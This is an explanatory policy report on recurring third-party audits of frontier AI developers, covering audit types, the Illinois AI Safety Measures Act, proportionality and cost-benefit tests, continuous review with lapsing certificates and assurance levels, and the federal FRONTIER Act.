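# Ongoing third-party audits of AI models: proportionality, cost and alternatives

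## What ongoing audits are and how proportionality is judged

An ongoing audit of an AI developer is an independent outside review that recurs or runs continuously for as long as a law covers the developer. These audits cover companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several US laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Many of these companies have published a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders, and many of a company's own employees and directors, can rarely tell whether it follows its plan.

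An auditor would fill that gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, makes a similar case in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It also warns that assessing AI remains an open problem because researchers still find it hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure.

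### Five ways of checking a developer

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of checking. Four questions separate them.

| | Who checks? | What? | Against what standard? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An independent outsider | A company's conduct, records and claims | A law, an outside standard or the company's own framework | An adverse report, and penalties where the law provides them |
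| Model evaluation | The developer or an outside tester | What a model can do and tends to do | Sometimes a danger threshold, often none | More safeguards, a delay or no release |
| Certification | An accredited or licensed body | A company, product or process | A published standard | No certificate, or the loss of one |
| Incident reporting | The developer itself | Harmful events and serious failures | A legal definition and a deadline | Officials learn of the event and may act |
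| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Whatever the law lets them demand | The law | Binding orders |

People most often confuse the terms "audit" and "evaluation". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who can then assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets the relevant standards. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model or of the organization behind it. The narrower term "model evaluation" covers tests of the model itself. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, lists the usual methods, including question sets, attempts to break a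 model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. An audit may draw on such tests, but a test score alone does not show whether the company acted on it.

In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes generating facts from analyzing evidence. When the evaluation group METR or the UK AI Security Institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it generates facts. When METR reviews Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analyzes evidence that the company has mostly gathered already. Buck suspects that the two jobs need different skills and doubts that one organization should do both. Brundage and colleagues want audits to combine the two, with a lead auditor who brings in specialists.

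An audit finding does not by itself compel a company to act. Homewood and colleagues describe companies that might respond to a bad review by delaying a release to fix everything, delaying it to fix a few key areas, or carrying on as before. A statute can add consequences. In Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

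Certification is usually based on an audit, but the public learns less about that audit. Anthropic, for instance, is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard. Technology companies commonly advertise such certificates but show the underlying audit reports only to people who sign confidentiality agreements.

Incident reporting depends on the developer noticing a problem and disclosing it. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the code, which should make companies more willing to file one. A government inspector doesn't have to wait for the company to report a problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European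 Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls from August 2, 2026.

### Three rhythms of review

Companies retrain AI models after release, connect them to new tools and change the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that, as a result, an accurate finding about a developer can become misleading within days or weeks. This is the main argument for repeating a review, which can be timed in three ways.

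Periodic reviews happen on a fixed schedule. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A fixed schedule assures outsiders that the next review will come. But employees also know when to behave well, and a developer may release several models between reviews.

Event-triggered review starts when something happens, such as a new model, a major change or a serious incident. Under the EU code, for example, a developer must update its risk report if it gives a released model access to new tools and the model can then do things that undermine the original case for its safety. The developer must finish the underlying assessment before the changed version reaches the market. (The developer does much of this work itself, so this is a better example of a trigger than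 of an outside audit.) Event-triggered reviews take place when the danger is highest. But companies will resist any review that can delay a release, problems can grow unnoticed between triggering events, and somebody has to decide which changes are big enough to require a review. Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has no consensus on which changes qualify.

Under continuous monitoring, an auditor's software might log the settings of a deployed model and raise an alert when the company switches off a safety filter that the auditor's conclusion depended on. Brundage and colleagues propose tying certificates to such alerts. Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it covers, and a material change in any of them would downgrade it until someone had reviewed the system again. Information security already has a milder version of this, since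 certified organizations must keep their controls running and correct weaknesses as conditions change. Much of what continuous monitoring would require for frontier AI does not exist yet, and auditors cannot yet reach the deepest of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for grading audit depth.

How often audits should happen depends on what they examine. Brundage and colleagues would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year because these change slowly, review training runs and releases as they occur, and leave fast-changing settings to automated checks. Homewood and colleagues keep to one review every 12 months even in their most thorough version, because extra reviews may cost more than they add. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, and several people signed both. A yearly review may be enough to check whether a company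 keeps its promises, but not to track a system that changes weekly. Signatories of the EU code reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework no longer works or that they have stopped following it.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law and its own framework require. An adequacy assessment checks whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the framework requires, so a developer can pass the audit and still fail the assessment.

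Homewood and colleagues describe how the first could work. Someone goes through the framework and writes down the outcomes it promises, then assigns several controls to each outcome. A control is a concrete policy or measure that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records any departures. One of their mock outcomes is that the safety case, a company's reasoned argument that a model is safe enough to use, stays accurate after release. It has five controls:

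- two staff members who monitor the safety case
- a procedure for escalating incidents to the engineer on call
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a review of threats every quarter
- a meeting after each release

Suppose a developer has all five controls in place. A week after the quarterly review, outsiders publish a way to bypass the model's safeguards against helping with dangerous pathogens. The monitors log it, the on-call engineer receives the report, and the product managers sort the complaints. But the framework doesn't require anyone to fix the safeguards or restrict the model before the next quarterly review. A compliance auditor would find all five controls present, while a reviewer judging adequacy would fail the developer because its model was open to misuse for most of three months.

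Conversely, a company with excellent safeguards could fail a compliance audit because it skipped a required meeting. Auditing a company against its own framework also gives it an incentive to make modest promises, because they are easier to keep.

Compliance is easier to write into law than adequacy because a reviewer can check facts such as whether a meeting took place. Judging adequacy requires a shared idea of how safe is safe enough, and CDT finds little agreement even on which risks are key. The EU code covers both in a single yearly assessment, calling them "adherence" and "adequacy", but it leaves that assessment to the developer.

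### Proportionality as a test

Proportionality is the legal principle that a public authority may burden people and firms only as far as its aim justifies. German courts structured it in stages, notably in a 1958 constitutional case about pharmacy licenses. It gained importance in European Community law from 1970. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* cites the 1989 Schräder judgment, in which the European Court of Justice counted proportionality among the general principles of Community law and applied it to financial charges on businesses. In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), the court applied the same formula to outright bans on an economic activity. Under this formula, a measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, the authority must choose the least onerous of several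 suitable measures, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The *Common Provisions* of the Treaty on European Union likewise require that EU action not exceed what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives.

ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of European administrative courts, divides the test into three parts. A duty is suitable if it serves its aim, necessary if no lighter duty would serve that aim equally well, and proportionate in the narrow sense if its benefits justify its burdens.

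Whether an audit duty is suitable depends on the lawmaker's aim. To reduce catastrophes, audits have to find dangerous failures and companies have to correct them, but accurate reports may be enough to show the public and other companies who keeps their promises. A yearly audit that comes months after each risky release could therefore do well at informing people but badly at reducing catastrophes. Justifying an ongoing duty also requires evidence of what the third or fourth audit adds to the first.

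An audit requirement is necessary only if no less burdensome measure would work as well. Incident reports cost less than audits, but officials receive them only when a developer has noticed something and admitted it. Whether reporting can replace audits therefore depends on how much developers miss or hide that auditors would find. Judging necessity also means considering lighter audit requirements, such as auditing fewer companies, auditing less often, or having several governments accept the same audit. The EU code takes this approach by matching the depth of scrutiny to the risk and excusing developers from repeating assessments that are still valid.

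The burdens considered in the third question include the auditor's fees, the time of engineers, lawyers and managers, delays, and the risk that secrets leak. Homewood and colleagues add the false sense of security that a mistaken clean report can create. They also observe that some costs stay the same however small the audit is, so an audit burdens a small company more than a large one.

The nearest US counterpart to this part of the test is cost-benefit analysis, which presidents have required of federal agencies for major rules, by executive order, since 1981. (Those orders do not bind state legislatures.) An analyst puts both sides into money where possible. An audit duty breaks even when

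reduction in the yearly probability of harm × size of the harm = yearly cost of the audits.

Suppose audits cost a developer a total of $2 million a year, and the harm at stake is $1 billion, the property damage threshold for catastrophic risk in the Illinois act. The audits pay for themselves if they lower the yearly probability of that harm by 0.2 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.8%. For a harm of $100 billion, a reduction of 0.002 points would be enough. Almost any audit looks cheap compared with a harm that large, which is a reason to assess suitability before comparing costs and benefits. If audits do not change what developers do, they do not reduce the probability of harm and have no benefit, however large the harm.

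A law can survive in court without doing well on all three questions. *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) explains that judges normally strike down an EU act only if it is manifestly disproportionate. They hold national measures to the stricter standard of the least restrictive means. The closest recent precedent comes from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that subjects the largest online platforms to heavy duties, including independent compliance audits. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged its designation as such a platform, citing its freedom to conduct a business among other rights. According to *Amazon must follow DSA's toughest obligations, EU judges rule* (Tar, 2025), the judges agreed that the act's requirements interfere with that freedom but found the interference justified and proportionate. The ruling suggests that EU judges will tolerate demanding duties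 for a few very large firms. A lawmaker still choosing between duties has the harder job of comparing them.

The five competing proposals are yearly compliance audits, continuous review by evaluators inside companies, reporting requirements first and audits later, certification by licensed private bodies, and government examination. Their supporters disagree about which developers to cover, what audits cost, whether repeated audits find and correct problems, whether there are enough independent auditors, and how much of a developer's confidential information an auditor must see.

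## The case for yearly compliance audits

Illinois was the first US state to require recurring outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Much of it follows laws that California and New York enacted in late 2025, under which the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the audit requirement is new. Advocates had pushed for audits in both earlier laws without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

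The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, MeriTalk reported. Before it passed, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee on May 13 that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from acting as an auditor. According to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026), amendments a week later specified who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The requests for these changes came from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill.

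### What the act requires

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to adopt a framework and have it audited begin a year later. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. From then on it must "annually retain" an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

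The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which is narrower than some summaries suggest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general. Section 10 requires the framework, a transparency report with each new model, and regular summaries to the state about the risks from models that a company uses internally. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so the required audit covers neither. An auditor would still deal with incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

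Curran's neighbor probably couldn't serve as an auditor under the final text. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting or consulting firm that hires a few specialists could qualify, and the text doesn't require a license or registration. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment and its size may not depend on the results. The developer still picks the auditor, and the act doesn't require it to change auditors after a set number of years.

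The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer may limit note-taking, forbid copies and insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models themselves, so the developer and auditor may have to argue over whether "materials" includes them.

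The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed and empowered senior people to carry them out
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them
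- the methods of the audit and the kinds of information behind it
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

"Substantially" and "material" leave much to the auditor's judgment. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act doesn't define internal controls. A natural reading is that they are the checks a company uses to make sure its staff follow the framework, such as a rule that a named executive must approve the risk assessment before a release. The assessment of these controls may be the most useful part of the report. A company can comply for a year by luck or because of one conscientious employee, and assessing its controls would show whether it is likely to comply the next year as well.

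Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer decides what to redact and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

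State officials appear to have no express right to see that unredacted copy, and DLA Piper finds none either. The act entitles them only to a redacted version on request. It does exempt unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might get one during a lawsuit. But an official who has read only the redacted version may not know there are grounds to sue.

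Only the Attorney General can seek the act's civil penalties. A developer violates the act if it skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework. The second rule gives the audit most of its legal force, because an auditor who records a material deviation from the framework may also have documented a violation. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in litigation. The penalties are small, though. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation would be about 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just above $500 million, the act's threshold for counting as large.

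### What the audit leaves out

An audit under the act can't stop a release. A developer doesn't need a clean report, or any report, before it deploys a model, and it has no duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

A hypothetical developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test each new model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons. In February 2028 the company is in a hurry, so it releases a model without the test. It retains an auditor in September, receives the report in December and publishes it in January 2029. The public then learns that the company broke its promise eleven months earlier, and the Attorney General can sue. By then the company may have replaced the model with a stronger one. If the framework had promised only to consult outside experts where appropriate, the auditor might have found nothing to report.

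Supporters acknowledge this limit. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, said a developer could pass such an audit with a model that was still "a risky thing to have out in the world." He called the act a huge step forward and said the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate the risks and judge when a model is ready for release.

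The act comes closest to an adequacy assessment where it requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before deploying a model. An auditor can check that the review took place and that the right people saw it, but this doesn't show whether they reached the right conclusion. Cooley expects AI audits to include verifying that safeguards work, but Section 10 requires this only if the developer's own framework commits it to safeguards that work to some stated level.

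### The supporters' case

The main argument for the act is that companies shouldn't judge their own compliance. The law firm Akerman observes that developers in California and New York must publish frameworks, but neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that they follow them. A penalty for breaking a promise doesn't deter much if nobody outside the company can tell when the promise is broken. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that Illinois would not have to rely on companies "simply asserting" that they had complied. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said in a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats that the act "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure."

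The politicians put more weight on power and precedent. Pritzker said at the signing that the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, wanted safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, and argued that governments had made each trustworthy by building safeguards, without banning it or leaving it alone. The comparison supports regulation in general better than it supports this audit, because Illinois does not require approval before a developer releases a model, as aviation regulators do before an aircraft design carries passengers.

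Wisor testified to senators that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon. The companies disclosed this danger without an auditor, which slightly weakens the case for audits. But outsiders also need to know what the companies did about it, and for that they mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

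Supporters also argue that the duty is modest. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the audit partly because it tests only compliance, given that safety benchmarks remain contested. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called many of the bill's requirements modest relative to the scale of the technology. In CNHI's report, he described transparency, testing and auditing as "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability." He also worried that these baseline standards could become the long-term norm.

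A light audit duty on a few very large companies is easy to defend as no heavier than necessary, and its costs are unlikely to outweigh a serious benefit. The remaining part of the proportionality test is harder to meet, because it requires showing that so light a duty reduces catastrophic risk. The NYU Stern center partly concedes this by asking developers to write concrete frameworks and other states to set substantive standards for them. Some labs' current commitments, such as a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input," are too vague to audit.

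OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, and Anthropic says it was the first lab to do so. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has often been at odds with OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed mandatory audits, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. OpenAI hopes that matching state laws will create a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) lists independent audits among the core elements of such laws, but warns states against "mission creep" into highly technical reviews, which he would leave to federal experts. On this view, states may check whether OpenAI keeps its promises, but the federal government should test what its models can do.

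The companies' support is fairly good evidence that the largest developers can manage the burden. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the three states' laws on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. OpenAI had therefore already done part of the work. The endorsements are much weaker evidence about whether audits will make models safer, since a company might welcome a rule because it works, or because it is mild and may prevent a stricter one.

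### Will the deadline create a profession?

NetChoice (2026), a trade association, objected that there are no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for these audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to develop them, and that the law will spur the growth of expertise and standards across the country. There isn't much evidence yet on whether that prediction is right.

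Some early signs are encouraging. Law firms are already telling developers to prepare. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one, and Crowell & Moring advises companies to start identifying qualified evaluators. An auditing firm considering hiring AI safety specialists now knows it will have customers, and roughly when.

The act won't require many audits. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but one company can train several models and needs only one audit a year. If there are about a dozen large frontier developers, the number of companies that had frameworks in 2025, the act will create work for a handful of audit teams. That may keep some specialist firms in business, but it is hardly enough to support a profession with its own training, examinations and discipline.

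The lack of standards is a bigger problem. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but the act doesn't direct any agency to write standards for frontier AI, and it creates no license that an auditor could lose for careless work. The NYU Stern center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Without guidance like this, a developer could meet the deadline with a cheap, shallow report, and auditors would produce more such reports if the market rewarded them.

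Other states are doing more than relying on demand. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. One requires a state agency to convene working groups on audit standards. The other sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. These measures may supply what Illinois left out, but they are weak evidence for the catalyst argument because none of them depends on the Illinois deadline.

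The history of accounting partly supports the argument. American states had licensed accountants for decades before Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s for companies that sell shares to the public, so the mandate enlarged an existing profession. Yet accountants adopted their first general auditing standards only in the late 1940s. A deadline can therefore succeed even if it comes before agreed standards, but the early audits may be uneven. The Illinois deadline will very likely produce firms that sell audits by 2028, but having common standards by then would require a good deal of luck or help from other governments.

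### Why once a year

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check the books of large corporations. Those firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and a single fraud can destroy one, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. But the example is less reassuring than the Coalition intends, because Andersen approved Enron's books despite having every reason to protect its reputation.

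The comparison with financial auditing does help explain why the audits are yearly. A financial auditor returns each year to examine a period that has ended and test whether the company's controls worked, rather than watching every transaction. Between audits, investors rely on quarterly figures, which get a lighter review, and on prompt announcements of major events. The Illinois system works much like this. Developers publish a transparency report with each new model, normally send the state a summary of internal risks every three months, and explain any material change to their framework within 30 days. The yearly audit then checks whether they did these things properly.

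A year is a reasonable interval for that purpose. Developers must already review their frameworks at least annually, and managers can plan for one audit a year more easily than for frequent ones. Monthly audits would cost far more, and auditors would keep finding the same committees and procedures. A single audit at the start would be cheaper, but it couldn't show whether a company kept its promises after its leadership changed or a competitor pulled ahead.

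The analogy with financial audits fails in two ways. Public companies in the United States follow common accounting rules, so investors can compare their audited accounts. Each AI developer writes its own framework, so two developers with clean audit reports may differ greatly in how cautious they are. A company can also correct false accounts later, at some cost to its investors, but nobody can undo a biological attack.

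The technology also changes faster than most companies' finances do. Wisor said that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would grow eightfold between yearly audits.

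## The case for continuous review and evaluators inside companies

An audit report describes a company at the time of the audit, but the company keeps changing afterward. Supporters of continuous review therefore want auditors to stay for years and keep revising their conclusions. Some want embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside the company with standing access to its models, records and staff.

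### How quickly a finding goes out of date

Engineers can make an AI product more dangerous without a new model, for instance by relaxing a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for the problem that arises when customers later use a different setup from the one an auditor tested. Parts that pass their own tests can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still contribute to the harm when other software has it carry out a long series of small steps.

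New models arrive quickly too. METR tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. That is slightly faster than the four months that Wisor cited in Illinois. At this pace,

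growth between audits = 2^(months between audits ÷ 3.6).

The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If the trend continued, that figure would grow as follows:

| Time between audits | Growth in time horizon | 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 10-fold | about 270 hours |
| 6 months | about 3.2-fold | about 86 hours |
| 3 months | about 1.8-fold | about 48 hours |

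Suppose an auditor reports in January that the best model can't carry out a certain cyberattack, which would take a skilled person 80 hours. If the attack resembles METR's tasks, models would reach an 80-hour horizon in five to six months. A half-yearly audit would catch the change at about the time it happened, but a yearly audit would leave the outdated finding in place for about another six months.

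This shows how fast a test of capabilities loses its value, but it doesn't show that risk grows tenfold a year. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the trend provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. A longer time horizon may not affect a particular danger for years, then increase it sharply once the model can finish the last step of an attack. A company may also improve its safeguards faster than its models improve. Other audit findings stay accurate for much longer, such as a finding that nobody at the company has the authority to stop a release.

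The trend is also smooth only on average. Capabilities reach the public in steps, mostly when a company releases a model, so an auditor who tested every new model before release would stay fairly up to date without staying at the company between releases. METR's figures therefore support event-triggered reviews at least as strongly as they support a permanent presence. And if capabilities are getting harder to measure, testing more often won't necessarily give auditors results they can trust.

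A better argument for working inside the company is that some risks arise before release. Developers run internal research models, previews for partners and tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship product can assess it correctly and still miss the company's riskiest system, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a rule requiring review at each release would not have covered it.

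An evaluator working inside a company can also see how people make decisions. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. A yearly auditor who asks in December why a company released a model in March has to rely on what people wrote down at the time and on memories that may be incomplete or self-serving.

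### Four levels of assurance

Keeping auditors inside a company for longer helps only if they can also see more. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe what auditors need to reach different degrees of confidence and which problems they could still miss.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can catch | What they may miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
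|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the systems' inner workings, full safety cases, sample logs, staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
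| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

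At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they check more for themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, ask staff in several departments how the company actually makes decisions, and verify that the model they examined is the one customers use.

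The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the lower levels look for mistakes and carelessness and assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. From AAL-3 on, they also look for deception, for example by comparing the computing power a company owns with the training runs it has disclosed. A long stay matters most at these levels, because a company that could hide problems during a three-week visit would struggle to hide them for three years from auditors who can question anyone.

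AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Several teams with no ties to one another would check the same company and destroy samples of its hardware to look for tampering. Employees could collect a bounty for revealing computing power the company had not accounted for. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

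They don't recommend requiring the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, yet. In January 2026 they described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, and they expected either to cost several million dollars a year. They want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced ones to move up to AAL-2 soon. For now, then, the most developed proposal for continuous review consists mostly of deeper audits with some monitoring, and research into the higher levels.

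### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues would schedule each review mainly, but not only, by how fast its subject changes. The security of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might change slowly but still need frequent checks, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. They would also have one lead auditor combine the results, because specialists who each check one part at a different time could all approve a company that is unsafe as a whole.

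An expiry date is the simplest way to keep a certificate from staying in force after its evidence is outdated. A more ambitious option is a "live" certificate, which lapses when one of its stated assumptions fails.

Suppose an auditor certifies in January that a company has adequate safeguards to keep its model from helping with biological weapons. The certificate rests on four assumptions: customers use version 4 of the model, a biology filter runs at a stated strictness, the model can't order laboratory supplies, and a safety committee approves every change to the other three. In February an engineer loosens the filter. Monitoring software detects the change within minutes and flags the certificate until someone has repeated the tests. In April the company tells the auditor that version 5 will arrive in May, so the auditor can test it beforehand and the certificate need not lapse. In June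 the committee stops meeting. No software monitors the meetings, so the auditor finds out in July during the half-yearly interviews.

It is hard to decide which changes should suspend a certificate. If every small adjustment does, the certificate will be suspended most of the time and customers will start to ignore it. If only large changes do, a company can make many small ones that add up to a large change without triggering a suspension. Financial auditors have conventions about how large an error must be before it matters, and Brundage and colleagues call for work on an equivalent for AI. In the meantime, an auditor could partly address the problem by adding up small changes and repeating the tests once they pass some total.

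A company can keep running its model after its certificate lapses. The lapse has an effect only if customers, insurers or government buyers require the certificate to do business with the company, or if a law attaches consequences to losing it.

### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require every large frontier developer to hire at least one independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the federal government licenses to assess AI developers. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Trahan's office, IVOs would make "ongoing assessments" of whether a developer's framework reduces catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. The office argues that private organizations can adapt faster than a federal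 regulator.

Obernolte and Trahan developed this idea in a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four other sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one and adds continuous review for the very largest developers. Unlike the Illinois act, it expressly gives the yearly auditor access to personnel and systems. The continuous part would work as follows:

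1. The developer hires a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. This includes models that the company uses only internally.
2. The IVO asks for unredacted records, systems and staff, and the developer must provide timely access. If the developer limits that access in any material way, the IVO must describe the limits in its report.
3. The IVO decides how often to report, but at least every six months. Each report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
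4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it is correcting any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those corrections are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.
5. If the IVO decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days.
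6. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use.

The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident.

The fifth step is the legal equivalent of a certificate that lapses. Suppose an IVO approves a developer's safeguards in January, the developer adds a powerful tool to its model on April 1, and the IVO concludes on April 10 that its approval no longer holds. Commerce Department officials would learn of this by April 17. The developer would have to propose corrections by April 24, the IVO would assess them by May 1, and the department would have both the proposed corrections and the assessment by May 8. By comparison, the public and the state waited eleven months in the Illinois example of the skipped biology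 test.

The bill's section on IVOs doesn't require a developer to warn its IVO before changing a model. The developer has to publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but it may do so on the day of deployment, so an IVO that wants to know earlier must keep asking. The July bill provides only "timely access upon request," so how well this works depends partly on what "timely" means. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes access "at any time," which would leave a reluctant company less room to delay.

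The bill also doesn't generally require a developer to carry out the corrections its IVO recommends. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it doesn't respond. Future regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Until then, a developer that answered promptly but did little would risk a bad opinion from its IVO, but would risk suspension only if the danger were imminent.

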